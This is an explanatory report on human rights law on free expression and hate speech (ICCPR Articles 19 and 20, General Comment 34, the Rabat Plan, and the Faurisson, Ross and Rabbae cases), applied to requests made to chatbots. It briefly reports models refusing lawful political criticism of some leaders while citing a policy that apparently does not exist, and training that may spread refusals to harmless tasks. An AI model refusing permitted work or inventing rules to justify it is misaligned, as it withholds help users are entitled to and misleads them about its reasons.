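# Free expression and the prohibition of hate speech: can human rights law decide what a language model should write?

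## The treaty, its two articles on speech, and what people ask chatbots to write

International human rights law protects freedom of expression and also requires governments to prohibit some advocacy of hatred. Both rules are in a treaty from 1966, when the speech that worried governments was delivered in public, printed or broadcast. People now cite the same rules in arguments about language models, the programs that write replies to requests in chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini.

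When a user asks a chatbot for something offensive, refusing may limit the user's access to ideas or to help in expressing them, while complying may supply the text for an attack on somebody else. Calvet-Bademunt, Mchangama and Anzabi (2025), of the think tank The Future of Free Speech, argue in *Freedom of Expression in Generative AI Models* that chatbots which refuse lawful topics narrow public debate as well as the single conversation, though they accept that companies need safeguards against incitement. The Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, also treats refusals as a free-expression problem. In *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), it points out that a model's refusal to produce political criticism can carry over into every product that other companies build on that model. Governments have mostly voiced the opposite worry. In *Promoting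 interreligious and intercultural dialogue and tolerance in countering hate speech* (2025), the UN General Assembly expressed "deep concern" about the growing misuse of AI to generate and spread hateful material.

Human rights law might be able to settle whether a chatbot should refuse or comply with a request, or it might leave that choice to the company that runs the chatbot. The answer depends first on what the treaty says and who interprets it.

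### The Covenant and its interpreters

The *International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights* (1966), or "the Covenant", is a UN treaty that entered into force in 1976. According to Wikipedia, 175 states are parties to it. Each commits to respect the rights in the treaty, secure them for everyone within its territory and jurisdiction, and pass any laws needed to do so. Companies cannot join, and the Covenant places no direct duty on a developer (the company that trains a model and writes the rules for its behavior).

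The Human Rights Committee monitors how states carry out the Covenant. Those states elect its eighteen members by secret ballot, but the members serve in a personal capacity, not as government delegates. According to *Giving meaning and effect to human rights*, a paper on the contributions of the Committee's members, the Committee mainly examines states' reports, decides complaints from individuals and writes general comments.

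A general comment is the Committee's published interpretation of some part of the treaty. The most important one on speech is *General comment No. 34* (2011), which interprets Article 19 and took two years of consultation and debate. The lawyer Sandy Coliver predicted at the time, in *Article 19: UN Reinforces Right to Freedom of Expression and Information*, that it would "carry strong weight before courts and tribunals," above all in the Middle East and Asia, which had no regional human rights court.

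The Rabat Plan of Action, a UN document on when hateful speech becomes incitement, is what international lawyers call "soft law", meaning authoritative guidance that is not itself binding. Soft law can gain standing through repetition. In its 2025 resolution, for example, the General Assembly called on states to adhere to UN instruments on the subject and specifically named the Rabat Plan. A state that ignores the plan still breaks no treaty unless it also breaks the Covenant.

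States can also limit the obligations they accept under a treaty. The *2011 Guide to Practice on Reservations to Treaties* defines a reservation as a unilateral statement, "however phrased or named," by which a state joining a treaty seeks to exclude or modify the legal effect of some of its provisions. When the United States ratified the Covenant in 1992, it made a reservation declaring that Article 20 "does not authorize or require legislation or other action" restricting free speech and association (reprinted in *US Ratification of International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights*). The Centre for Civil and Political Rights, in *Reservations and declarations made by State parties* (2017), listed seventeen states with a reservation or declaration on Article 20. It marked ten of the seventeen as directed at the article's first paragraph, which bans propaganda for war, so the total overstates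 dissent over the provision on hatred. The Committee accepts reservations to particular elements of the right to free expression, but it regards a general reservation to that right as incompatible with the purpose of the Covenant.

### What Articles 19 and 20 say

Article 19 protects everyone's right to hold opinions without interference and to seek, receive and share information and ideas of all kinds, across borders and through any medium.

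Article 19 protects seeking, receiving and imparting ideas, so it matters for people who use chatbots, even though a chatbot itself has no rights under the Covenant. A person who asks a chatbot for the arguments on some question is seeking and receiving ideas, and a person who asks for a draft to publish is preparing to impart them. The Committee reads the article broadly. It counts electronic and internet-based means of expression as protected, and it holds that the right "embraces even expression that may be regarded as deeply offensive." A state may still restrict such expression if the restriction passes a three-part test covering its basis in law, its aim and its necessity.

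Article 20(2) requires states to prohibit by law any "advocacy of national, racial or religious hatred" that amounts to "incitement to discrimination, hostility or violence."

Article 19 therefore *permits* states to restrict some speech, while Article 20(2) *requires* them to. The Committee considers the two articles compatible and holds that a prohibition under Article 20 must also meet the conditions of Article 19, as the legal newsletter IRIS reported when General Comment 34 appeared. Whether Article 20(2) applies depends largely on what counts as "incitement," for which the Rabat Plan offers a six-factor test.

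### A term without a treaty definition

Neither article uses the expression "hate speech," and no treaty defines it. In a 2025 resolution, the General Assembly acknowledged that there is no universally agreed definition and stressed the importance of working on one. It also declared itself "convinced that there is no justification for hate speech" and called on developers to counter it with measures that include safeguards in the training of models. Without an agreed definition, a developer that wants to comply has to choose one.

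The UN Strategy and Plan of Action on Hate Speech, which the Secretary-General launched in June 2019, contains a working definition of hate speech for the UN's own use. It covers "any kind of communication in speech, writing or behaviour" that attacks a person or group, or uses "pejorative or discriminatory language" about them, because of their religion, ethnicity, nationality, race, color, descent, gender or "other identity factor." That last phrase leaves the list open, and the UN's explanatory page *Understanding hate speech* gives further examples, including disability, health status and sexual orientation. The same page excludes remarks about states, their symbols and officials, and about religious leaders and tenets of faith. The definition therefore covers ridicule of believers but not of their doctrine, though this distinction is harder to apply to most actual jokes about religion.

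According to the page, its working definition is not a legal one and covers more than incitement. It is broader than Article 20(2) in three ways. First, the article lists only national, racial and religious hatred. A pamphlet that stirs up hostility toward women is hate speech under the working definition but falls outside the article's literal terms, though a state may still have good grounds for restricting it under Article 19. Second, the article requires advocacy of hatred, whereas a single contemptuous word about a group can satisfy the working definition. Third, the advocacy must amount to incitement, which depends on what it stirs an audience to do. The working definition has no such requirement, so it would cover even a slur that a man mutters to himself in an empty room.

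The UN's own officials deal with this breadth by grading. The UN Office on Genocide Prevention, in *Countering and Addressing Online Hate Speech* (2023), divides the material that the working definition covers into three levels of severity:

| Level | What belongs there | What a state may or must do |
|---|---|---|
| Top | Direct and public incitement to genocide; incitement in the sense of Article 20(2) | Must prohibit it |
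| Intermediate | Certain other forms of hate speech | May prohibit it, if the restriction passes the three-part test |
| Bottom | Expression that may be offensive, shocking or disturbing but does not meet the conditions for restriction | Must leave it free |

Calling a text hate speech therefore doesn't settle whether a government must ban it, may ban it or must leave it alone. A company rule that bans "hate speech" without further detail is ambiguous in the same way.

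### Five sample requests

The following requests are invented, but none is far-fetched. In each case an adult user types the request into a general-purpose chatbot.

1. The user asks for a list of the arguments for excluding transgender women from women's sport.
2. The user asks for a social media post that calls for an end to immigration from countries of one particular religion.
3. The user asks for a demeaning joke about an ethnic group, to share in a private chat.
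4. The user asks for a leaflet that urges neighbors to drive an ethnic group out of the area before a march on Friday.
5. The user asks for a speech by a Nazi official, for a character in a play.

Request 1 closely follows a prompt from a 2024 study by Mchangama and Calvet-Bademunt. They asked chatbots for the main arguments behind various controversial claims, including that transgender women should not compete in women's tournaments, and then for Facebook posts supporting and opposing each claim. They described the material they sought as "soft" hate speech, meaning speech that may cause pain to members of a community but is not intended to harm and that international human rights law does not recognize as incitement. Many disputes are about whether a given text fits that description.

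The change from a list of arguments to a post is deliberate in the samples, as it was in the study. A list of arguments informs the person who asked for it, while a post is meant to persuade other people. Models seem to respond to this difference. When Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues repeated the exercise in 2025 with eight models, all but DeepSeek's were more willing to set out abstract arguments than to write social media content.

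The remaining samples vary other things that might matter, such as the size of the audience, whether the text calls for action by a certain day, and whether the hateful words belong to the user or to a character. The chatbot has only the user's word for some of this, since it cannot see the private chat in request 3 or check whether the play in request 5 exists. The text can also spread beyond where the user promised to put it. For example, a speech written for the stage can circulate the next day without the rest of the play.

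### How a developer shapes the answer

How a chatbot responds to such requests depends largely on the developer's earlier decisions, although the developer does not intend every result. The Oversight Board describes several layers at which companies influence a model's output, from the choice of training data to automatic checks on the finished product. For this report, they can be grouped into written rules, training, and filters around the model.

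A developer's written rules include terms of acceptable use, which are addressed to users, and descriptions of how the model itself should behave. OpenAI's Model Spec is of the second kind, and the company calls it a "formal framework for model behavior" in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026). Anthropic trains its Claude models to follow a "constitution" of behavioral principles. According to *SpecEval* (2025), a study of how well models follow such documents, OpenAI's guidelines range from explicit safety constraints, such as avoiding extremist content, to subjective matters, such as expressing empathy.

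A written rule has no effect on a model until training puts it into practice. In the first stage of training, the model learns to predict text from an enormous collection of writing, and the developer decides what to leave out. The resulting model can imitate nearly any style in the collection, including bigotry. In later stages, the developer adjusts the model using examples of good answers. People or other models also rate its attempts, and training makes highly rated kinds of answer more likely. If the raters mark down demeaning jokes, the model becomes less likely to write them. This tendency may extend to cases that nobody rated. A model whose training discourages ethnic jokes may also refuse to explain why one is offensive, or to write the villain's lines in request 5.

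The outer layer operates while the chatbot is in use. The developer, or a business building a product on the model, can put standing instructions before the user's message. Separate automatic filters can also check the request or the draft answer and block it. Two chatbots that run on the same model may therefore treat the same request differently.

It is hard to tell from outside which layer produced a particular refusal. Asking the model helps little because, as the Oversight Board warns, the reasons models give for their output do not reliably explain it. In the Board's tests, some models declined to write critical flyers about leaders such as Xi Jinping, citing a general policy against criticizing named world leaders that, as far as the Board could tell, did not exist. The same models wrote the flyer when the leader was Donald Trump or King Charles III.

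## Article 19: when speech may be restricted

Article 19 protects opinions more strongly than speech. Its first paragraph protects the right to hold opinions, and the Covenant allows no exception to it. In General Comment 34, the UN Human Rights Committee applies this to all opinions, including those about history. A state may not criminalize holding an opinion, or arrest, harass or stigmatize people for their actual or supposed opinions. States may not suspend the right even in an emergency, and the Committee considers any reservation to it incompatible with the treaty's purpose. A government that searched people's chatbot histories for signs of racist opinions and arrested them for those opinions would presumably violate Article 19's first paragraph, even if it could lawfully have stopped them from publishing the same views.

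The second paragraph protects the freedom to seek, receive and impart ideas. The Committee applies it to political argument, journalism, teaching, art and religious discourse, among other things. The protection extends to offensive expression, so a government can't restrict a text just because it is offensive. It has to justify the restriction under the third paragraph.

That third paragraph states that freedom of expression carries "special duties and responsibilities" and may therefore be subject to certain restrictions. The Committee warns that restriction must remain the exception and freedom the norm, and it doesn't read the phrase to mean that people have to earn the right by speaking responsibly. De Baets (2018), in *Laws Governing the Historian's Free Expression*, argues that the responsibilities fall first on states, which must respect and protect free expression. He accepts that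 some speakers also have duties, such as teachers, who should not use their authority to express discriminatory views.

### The three-part test

A restriction must meet all three conditions of the test, and the state must show that it does. To see how the conditions differ, suppose a government wants to punish people who publish offensive text written by a chatbot.

**Legality** requires that the law be accessible to the public and precise enough for people to know how to behave. The law must also guide the officials who enforce it and may not give them unlimited discretion. If the imaginary law prohibits text "harmful to social harmony," it fails this requirement, since neither a user nor a prosecutor could tell what the phrase covers.

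Traditional, religious and customary rules do not qualify as law for this purpose. Whether judge-made law qualifies is less clear. ISHR's *Human Rights Committee adopts General Comment 34 on freedom of expression*, a report by a Geneva human rights organization, describes a dispute over a draft sentence that mentioned statutes and, in brackets, case law. The United States proposed deleting the sentence because it thought the meaning of "law" was evident. Committee member Rajsoomer Lallah wanted to keep a reference to statutes so that the text would not appear to leave every decision to the courts. The Committee deleted the sentence.

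**Legitimate aim.** A government may restrict speech only to protect the rights or reputations of others, national security, public order, public health or morals. As De Baets points out, it therefore cannot rely on "national pride" or "insult to the fatherland." If it restricts speech to protect morals, it cannot base the restriction on the principles of a single tradition. The UN Human Rights Committee also rejects blasphemy laws unless the speech amounts to incitement under Article 20(2), and even then the law must pass the three-part test.

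If the government rewrites its law to prohibit mockery of national customs, the law fails the legitimate aim requirement. A ban on text that demeans an ethnic group probably passes, because "the rights of others" is broad. The phrase covers rights found elsewhere in human rights law, and the "others" may be members of a religious or ethnic community. A government will therefore rarely have trouble naming a legitimate aim for restricting racist speech.

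Most of the difficult disputes are about the condition that a restriction be **necessary and proportionate**. The restriction must be capable of protecting the interest at stake, must be the least intrusive way to do so, and must not limit expression more than the interest justifies. The Committee gives the example of a ban on commercial advertising in one language, meant to protect a particular community's language. The ban fails the necessity test if the state could protect that language without restricting expression.

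The state must also identify the precise threat and establish "a direct and immediate connection between the expression and the threat." A general concern about rising hatred would not justify the imaginary law. The government would have to explain what harm the text could cause, to whom, and why a milder response would not work. The form of the expression and how it spreads also matter, and the Committee places an especially high value on open debate about public figures.

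International courts often leave national authorities some room to judge what their own society needs, which the European Court of Human Rights calls a "margin of appreciation." The Committee rejects this idea for Article 19. It decides for itself whether a restriction was necessary, so it demands specific reasons from the state. The Siracusa Principles of 1984, earlier UN guidance that De Baets quotes, were less strict and gave states "a certain margin of discretion" over public morals.

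In practice, the Committee's independence has limits. Its decisions on individual complaints are not legally binding. The Committee also cannot carry out its own investigations, and it generally does not reassess facts that domestic courts have found, as De Baets explains in *The United Nations Human Rights Committee's View of the Past* (2017). A state therefore has an advantage when its courts have already examined the speech and described its effects. France and Canada both benefited from this in the two cases that follow.

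### Faurisson v. France

In 1996, the UN Human Rights Committee decided *Robert Faurisson v. France*, a complaint by a former literature professor in Lyon who denied the Holocaust. In July 1990, France passed the Gayssot Act, which made it an offense to contest the crimes against humanity for which the Nuremberg tribunal had convicted Nazi leaders. That September, a monthly magazine published an interview in which Faurisson denied that the Nazis had murdered Jews in gas chambers and called the historical account a fraud. Eleven associations of resistance fighters and deportees brought a private criminal action. A Paris court convicted Faurisson and the magazine's editor, and an appeals court upheld the judgment in 1992, ordering the two men to pay about 374,000 francs in total.

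Faurisson argued that the Act censored historical research. France replied that the Covenant gives nobody a right to destroy the rights of others, and that Article 20(2) required France to prohibit such speech. It asked the Committee to dismiss the claim on those grounds or, failing that, to find that the conviction satisfied Article 19. The Committee applied the three-part test.

On legality, the Committee found that the Gayssot Act was a law and that the French courts had interpreted it in a way that complied with the Covenant. On the aim, it reasoned that Faurisson's statements, read in context, could create or strengthen antisemitic feeling, so his conviction protected the Jewish community's right "to live free from fear of an atmosphere of anti-semitism." On necessity, it noted France's argument that the Act helped fight racism, and a minister's description of Holocaust denial as the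 principal vehicle for antisemitism. Because nothing in the material before it undermined France's position, the Committee held that the restriction was necessary and that France had not violated Article 19.

The Human Rights Committee's reasoning on necessity in *Faurisson v. France* (1996) is thin. *Denial of Genocide and Crimes against Humanity* (Kučs, 2014) criticizes the Committee for failing to review the point rigorously. The Committee never answered Faurisson's objection that France had offered no proof that his writings incited anyone to antisemitism. It came close to accepting the link between speech and threat because nobody had disproved it, though General Comment 34 later required states to establish that link.

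Seven members signed five separate opinions, all agreeing with the result. Elizabeth Evatt and David Kretzmer wrote the most detailed analysis of necessity, and Eckart Klein co-signed it. The much-quoted warning that the power to restrict speech "must not be interpreted as license to prohibit unpopular speech" comes from their opinion, not the Committee's decision. Evatt and Kretzmer pointed out that much offensive speech affects somebody's rights or reputation. If naming one of the listed aims were enough, a government could prohibit almost anything that offended people, so the test depends heavily on necessity.

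Evatt and Kretzmer concluded that the Gayssot Act was disproportionate because it punished people regardless of their intent or whether their words tended to incite antisemitism, and seemed to prohibit even honest research. They judged Faurisson's conviction differently because the French courts had examined what he actually said. He had singled out Jewish historians and implied that Jews had invented the story of the gas chambers for their own purposes. Evatt and Kretzmer admitted that his statements were not clearly the kind of incitement that Article 20(2) requires states to prohibit, but argued that a narrow law against incitement may fail to protect people from hatred presented as scholarship.

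Lallah, by contrast, had no doubt that the statements incited hostility and discrimination, given the French courts' findings. He preferred to uphold the conviction under Article 20(2), partly because he feared that governments would claim "necessity" too readily under Article 19. He also objected that the French parliament had decided in advance that denial was antisemitic, which he thought the courts should decide. Prafullachandra Bhagwati defended the Act because its purpose was to prevent antisemitism, but said that a law prohibiting the mere denial of a historical event would violate the Covenant.

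These members considered the same interview and treaty. They agreed that France could punish Faurisson but disagreed about whether he had committed incitement and whether the statute was acceptable.

### The rejection of memory laws

The Gayssot Act is a "memory law," a law that prescribes or prohibits certain views of the past. Fifteen years after the state won *Faurisson*, the UN Human Rights Committee declared in paragraph 49 of General Comment 34 that "laws that penalize the expression of opinions about historical facts" are incompatible with the Covenant. It added that the Covenant does not permit a general prohibition of mistaken opinions or incorrect interpretations of past events. In a footnote, the Committee identified these laws as "so called 'memory-laws'" and cited *Faurisson*.

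The Committee knew that the paragraph was controversial. During the first reading, one member warned colleagues that they would be taking "a radical position" (UN Geneva, *Human Rights Committee Concludes First Reading of Draft General Comment*, 2010). At the final reading, three states wanted to delete the paragraph, while one state and several nongovernmental organizations wanted to strengthen it (UN Geneva, *Human Rights Committee Adopts General Comment*, 2011). ISHR reports that the Committee replaced "past events" with "historical facts" and removed the words "memory laws" from the main text, mainly because Germany found the earlier wording ambiguous.

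In *New General Comment on Freedom of Expression* (2011), a human rights blogger asked whether the Committee had reversed its decision in *Faurisson*. There is a good argument that it had not. In 1996, the Committee ruled only on one man's conviction. It expressly declined to review the Act in the abstract and warned that the Act might lead to violations in other circumstances. Paragraph 49 still allows restrictions that pass the three-part test or that Article 20 requires. A state could therefore punish someone for using Holocaust denial to stir up hatred of Jews, but not simply for being wrong about history.

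A conviction needs a valid law, so a conviction under a memory law that is incompatible with the Covenant should fail the legality condition, unless the courts can repair the law by interpreting it narrowly. Evatt, Kretzmer and Lallah relied on the French courts' examination of Faurisson's statements in roughly this way. Kučs also connects paragraph 49 with the separate opinions, treating both as evidence of the Committee's reluctance to accept blanket restrictions. The result in *Faurisson* can therefore be reconciled with paragraph 49, but mainly through the separate opinions, because the Committee's own discussion of necessity would not meet the standard it now sets for states.

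It is also unclear what the word "opinions" covers. France had told the Committee that its Act did not punish opinion, only the denial of a universally recognized historical reality. De Baets finds a "right to err" in paragraph 49, but says that it applies more to opinions than to facts, because evidence can show that a factual statement is false. A government could use that distinction to defend a law against denying a well-documented genocide, but the argument is not very convincing, because people who deny a genocide usually present their denial as an interpretation of the evidence. A state that relies on the three-part test must at least show more than that a statement about history is false.

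### Ross v. Canada

The complainant in the UN Human Rights Committee's *Malcolm Ross v. Canada* (2000) taught remedial reading in New Brunswick. Outside work, he published books and pamphlets that attacked Judaism and alleged an international Jewish conspiracy. A Jewish parent in the district complained that the school board was discriminating against Jewish students by failing to act. A board of inquiry found no evidence that Ross had expressed these views in class, but it heard students describe name-calling and swastikas carved into the desks of Jewish children. The board had no direct evidence that his writings had caused this, but considered it reasonable to expect that they had influenced some of the students' behavior.

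The board of inquiry ordered the school board to remove Ross from the classroom and find him another job. It also ordered his immediate dismissal if he published anything further about a Jewish conspiracy. Canada's Supreme Court upheld the removal but not the threat of dismissal, which amounted to a permanent ban on his speech. Ross spent one week on unpaid leave and moved to an office position.

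Canada argued before the Committee that Ross's complaint was inadmissible because his writings were the kind of advocacy that Article 20(2) requires states to prohibit. The Committee had refused to consider a complaint about recorded antisemitic telephone messages for that reason in *J.R.T. and the W.G. Party v. Canada* (1983). In Ross's case, however, it held that a restriction on speech that may fall under Article 20 must also satisfy Article 19(3). The claim that Article 20 requires the restriction is relevant but does not replace the three-part test. Without this rule, a government could avoid the test by calling a critic's speech incitement.

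The Committee still ruled for Canada. It accepted that removing Ross from teaching restricted his expression, even though he lost little or no money. It noted that the law contained "vague criteria," but declined to reconsider the Supreme Court's finding that the legal basis was sufficient. The restriction aimed to protect Jewish people's rights, including their right to public education free from prejudice. In finding it necessary, the Committee relied on teachers' influence over young students and on the "special duties and responsibilities" in Article 19. It also accepted the Supreme Court's view that it was reasonable to anticipate a causal link between the writings and the "poisoned" school environment. Since Ross had quickly received another position, the Committee found that the restriction went no further than necessary.

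A link that is reasonable to anticipate is weaker than the "direct and immediate connection" in General Comment 34. Yet the Committee cited *Ross* in that 2011 comment, both as an example of a restriction that passed the necessity test and as authority that the Covenant protects deeply offensive expression. The standard may have been weaker because Ross lost a particular role but remained free to publish. The Committee might well demand stronger evidence before accepting a prison sentence for the same pamphlets.

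### What the test leaves to judgment

Suppose the imaginary law now prohibits publishing text that demeans an ethnic group, and a court fines a user for sending the joke from request 3 to six friends. The three-part test gives the judge questions to answer, but it doesn't specify how likely or how serious the harm must be before a fine is proportionate. It also doesn't specify what to do when a milder measure, such as public education, would restrict less speech but also prevent less harm. The small audience counts in the user's favor, but the Committee has not set a number of readers at which the outcome would change.

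One judge might uphold the fine, reasoning that repeated contempt gradually makes discrimination acceptable. Another might overturn it because they could not say what this joke was likely to cause. General Comment 34 supports the second ruling, since it requires a specific threat. The first judge could cite *Ross*, where the Committee accepted an inference about how years of publications affected a school district, though a private chat among six friends is very different from a public school.

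Even if the fine passed the test, Article 19 would permit it but not require it. A country could choose whether to punish the joke without violating the Covenant, unless the joke amounts to incitement under Article 20(2).

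## Article 20 and the Rabat test: when hatred must be prohibited

Article 20(2) is one sentence long, and nearly every word in it narrows the duty to prohibit. If a country copied that sentence into its criminal code, a prosecutor seeking to convict the sender of the joke would have to prove not only that the joke was hateful, but also that the sender was advocating hatred and that the advocacy amounted to incitement.

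### The elements of Article 20(2)

The Covenant does not define "advocacy" or "incitement". The UN Human Rights Committee has not defined them either, as two of its members, Sarah Cleveland and Mauro Politi, acknowledged in 2016. Their opinion accompanies the Committee's decision in *Rabbae v. the Netherlands*, its first on the merits of a complaint under Article 20(2). The decision was published as the UN Human Rights Committee's *Views adopted by the Committee under article 5 (4)* (2017). The Rabat Plan, in an addendum to OHCHR's *Annual report of the United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights* (2013), takes its definitions from the Camden Principles, which ARTICLE 19, a free speech campaign group, prepared in 2009 after discussions with legal experts.

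Under the Camden definitions, *advocacy* requires an intention to publicly promote hatred of the target group. A historian who reprints a racist pamphlet to criticize it is not advocating hatred, and neither is someone who copies the pamphlet into a private diary.

*Hatred* means intense and irrational emotions of "opprobrium, enmity and detestation" toward the group. It must also be national, racial or religious, and directed at people, so an attack on a religion's doctrines falls outside the clause unless it also attacks the believers.

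*Incitement* refers to statements that create an imminent risk of discrimination, hostility or violence against members of the group. Cleveland and Politi stress that Article 20 requires incitement as well as advocacy of hatred. They point out that the drafters added this requirement because some feared that governments would abuse a ban on all advocacy of hatred.

Of the three results the clause lists, *violence* is the easiest to recognize. *Discrimination* would include refusing to rent apartments to members of a religion, so a leaflet urging landlords to do this could be incitement even if it opposed violence. *Hostility* is harder to recognize because the Camden Principles define it as the same emotion as hatred. Inciting hostility then means making other people hate, whether or not they act on it. Smulders (2026), in *International law and the challenge of disinformation*, finds that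 international law still does not clearly define the boundaries of either "incitement" or "hostility."

Finally, the state must ensure that such advocacy is *prohibited by law*. The drafters considered and rejected wording that would have made incitement a crime. In *Rabbae*, the UN Human Rights Committee confirmed that civil and administrative penalties can also count as prohibition. A state might therefore meet its obligation in some cases by letting the targets of incitement sue for damages or for a court order against further statements.

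### The vote of 1961

The clause divided governments from the start. The UN Commission on Human Rights, which prepared the draft Covenant, voted eleven to three, with the Soviet Union, Ukraine and Poland abstaining, for a version that covered incitement to hatred or violence. According to JTA's *U.N. Commission Recommends Outlawing of Racial Incitement*, the World Jewish Congress had urged the Commission to accept the principle, reminding it of the murder of millions of Jews.

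In October 1961, the draft reached the General Assembly's Third Committee, where all member states could vote on it. Sixteen countries proposed an amendment covering incitement to discrimination, hostility or violence. Supporters argued that discrimination and hostility often lead to violence, so a law that covered only violence would come too late. At the meeting where delegates voted on the clause, one warned that fear and hatred could make individuals and nations lose their sense of proportion (United Nations, 1961).

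The UN General Assembly's *Draft International Covenants on Human Rights* (1961) records that opponents mostly said they shared the aim but objected to the wording, especially the word "hostility." The Australian delegate said its dictionary meaning included unfriendliness and even contrariness, so a government might use the clause to ban "a mere difference of view." The British delegate called hostility a "completely subjective notion." Canada's delegate said courts knew how to deal with incitement to violence, but incitement to hostility was too vague for a legal text. Norway's delegate, speaking for the five Nordic countries, predicted that the people the clause was supposed to protect might become its victims. Romania's delegate replied that the amendment left no room for misinterpretation.

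The Third Committee voted separately on the words "discrimination, hostility or" and kept them by 43 to 21, with 19 abstentions. It then adopted the whole paragraph by 50 to 18, with 15 abstentions. The Soviet bloc and most African and Asian delegations voted in favor. The United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, the Nordic countries and the Netherlands voted against. Some states later limited their obligations through reservations.

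### Ideas of racial superiority

Article 4 of the 1965 UN convention against racial discrimination goes further than Article 20(2) of the Covenant. It requires states to punish the "dissemination of ideas based on racial superiority or hatred." An essay that ranks races by their supposed worth but doesn't urge readers to do anything fits the words of Article 4, but it falls under Article 20(2) only if it also amounts to incitement. Cleveland and Politi use this contrast to show how narrow Article 20(2) is.

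The two treaties are closer in practice than their wording suggests. In 2013, the committee that monitors the racial discrimination convention advised states to reserve criminal punishment for serious cases and to consider the speaker's intention and the likelihood that the audience would act. However, the text of Article 4 of that convention still covers ideas of racial superiority. A state that has joined both treaties may therefore have a duty to act against an essay that the Covenant alone would not require it to prohibit.

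### What states must, may and may not prohibit

In paragraphs 50 to 52 of General Comment 34, the UN Human Rights Committee accepts that Article 20 may be *lex specialis* to Article 19 (a special rule that takes priority over a general one), but only in that it requires states to respond with a legal prohibition.

Speech therefore falls into the three classes described earlier: speech that a state must prohibit, may restrict or must leave alone. Even a ban on speech in the first class has to pass the three-part test, as the Committee held in *Ross*.

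The Committee denies that Articles 19 and 20 conflict, though Article 20 might seem to require a ban that fails Article 19's test of necessity. A state can probably satisfy both by choosing a narrower law or a lighter penalty. For example, if prison would be a disproportionate response to a particular act of incitement, the state could prohibit the act through civil law instead. Article 20 also can't justify a broad law against offensive speech just because the law also covers incitement. The state must defend the rest of the law under Article 19.

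### The Rabat Plan of Action

General Comment 34 treats incitement as a narrow class but does not explain how a judge should recognize it. The UN's human rights office, OHCHR, had already begun a project on this problem. It held regional workshops in Vienna, Nairobi, Bangkok and Santiago in 2011. Experts adopted the Rabat Plan of Action at a final meeting in Rabat, Morocco, on October 5, 2012. About 45 experts took part in the project, including UN officials, members of treaty committees and a representative of ARTICLE 19. Governments could send observers, but they did not negotiate or adopt the text as they would a treaty.

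In 2012 the Special Rapporteur on freedom of expression, an independent expert, told the United Nations that the workshops had revealed large differences among countries' laws, court practices and policies. Many countries had no law against incitement, while others had vague laws that officials could easily abuse. According to OHCHR, the experts saw a pervasive pattern of authorities failing to prosecute "real" incitement while persecuting minorities under the guise of incitement laws, as the Norwegian delegate had feared half a century earlier.

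The experts recommended that states distinguish three tiers of expression:

- expression that constitutes a criminal offense;
- expression that is not criminal but may justify a civil suit or administrative sanctions;
- expression that justifies no legal sanction but still raises concerns about tolerance, civility and respect for others' rights.

These tiers separate kinds of sanction rather than a state's duties, so they do not match the three classes in General Comment 34. Since Article 20(2) does not always require criminal punishment, some speech that a state must prohibit could belong in the plan's second tier. The experts called criminal sanctions a last resort and suggested alternatives such as damages, a right of correction and a right of reply.

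Although the plan is soft law, it has influenced other institutions. In *Taking Stock of the Impact of the Rabat Plan of Action*, Parmar (2018) found that several UN experts, the committee on racial discrimination and the European Court of Human Rights had referred to it. She considers its six-factor test for criminal incitement perhaps its most distinctive feature.

### The six factors

The test directs a court to look beyond the words themselves. Each factor can count for or against a speaker, depending on the evidence.

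**Context** covers the social and political conditions when the person spoke and when the speech circulated. Evidence might include recent attacks on the group or a history of violence around elections. A demand that a minority leave town is more alarming after someone has burned down its shops. But political tension alone does not establish incitement, because people may most need to argue freely about immigration, religion or crime during such periods.

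The court next considers the **speaker**, especially the speaker's standing with the audience. A mayor, preacher or militia leader may have authority that an anonymous heckler lacks, and someone unknown to the general public may have complete authority within a small armed group. The relevant evidence includes any office the speaker holds and how the audience has responded to earlier appeals. High office does not always favor punishment, because a politician's views on public questions also receive strong protection.

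On **intent**, the plan requires more than negligence or recklessness. A bookseller who knows that a hateful book might provoke an attack, and sells it anyway, may be reckless, but the sale does not meet the standard unless the bookseller also intends to incite readers against the group the book targets. The experts reasoned that Article 20 covers "advocacy" and "incitement," not just distributing material. They described incitement as a triangular relationship among the speaker, the target group and the audience. A court can infer intent from repeated appeals or private messages about the speech's purpose. A speaker's statement that they meant no harm is also evidence, though a careful speaker may include it only to avoid prosecution.

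For **content and form**, a court considers how provocative and direct the speech was, its style, its arguments and how balanced those arguments were. An order to attack a named neighborhood is more direct than a complaint about its residents. An academic style may suggest an attempt to inform, but a speaker can also present hatred as scholarship, as *Faurisson* showed. The court therefore has to read the disputed passage together with the rest of the work.

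The **extent** of the speech includes its reach, frequency, medium and public nature. A single leaflet usually reaches fewer people than a national broadcast, and sales or viewing figures can help show the difference. The experts also included whether the audience had the means to act on the incitement. A speech to twenty armed men outside a house may be more dangerous than a post that a million people read and ignore.

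The last factor is **likelihood**, including imminence. Incitement is an *inchoate* crime, meaning a person can commit it even if nobody carries out the act they encouraged. A court must still find a "reasonable probability" that the speech would lead its audience to act against the group, and the causal link must be rather direct. Previous violence after similar speeches would support that finding. A later attack would not be enough by itself, because the attacker might have had other reasons or never heard the speech.

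The plan is not entirely consistent about this standard. The Camden definition it borrows requires an "imminent risk," while the likelihood factor requires a reasonable probability. The two overlap, but a speech could make an attack probable next year without making it imminent. The standard is also hard to apply to hostility. A broadcast that makes thousands of listeners detest their neighbors, but is unlikely to make any of them act, could fall within Article 20(2) as incitement to hostility and still fail the test for a criminal offense. A state could respond with a civil or administrative prohibition.

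### The factors in the case of Geert Wilders

*Rabbae* concerned public statements by Geert Wilders, a Dutch member of parliament and the founder of the Party for Freedom. Between 2006 and 2009, the police received hundreds of reports about his remarks on Muslims and immigrants. Prosecutors declined to charge him, but several people challenged that decision, and the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ordered his prosecution. The Amsterdam District Court acquitted him in June 2011 of insulting a group and of inciting hatred and discrimination.

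The trial ended before the experts adopted the Rabat Plan. The UN Human Rights Committee did not apply the plan's six factors when it later considered the case, but its decision contains evidence on all six.

On context, the Dutch court noted that immigration and multicultural society were major subjects of public debate. It reasoned that fierce debate requires more room for free expression, including statements that offend, shock or disturb. The complainants saw growing racism and hatred of Muslims in the same period. Both accounts could be true, so context does not clearly favor either side.

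Wilders's position gave him influence over a large political following, which is a reason to treat his words as dangerous, but the same position also strengthened his claim to protection. The Dutch government told the Committee that politicians should avoid encouraging intolerance, but that states need extremely compelling reasons to restrict political speech.

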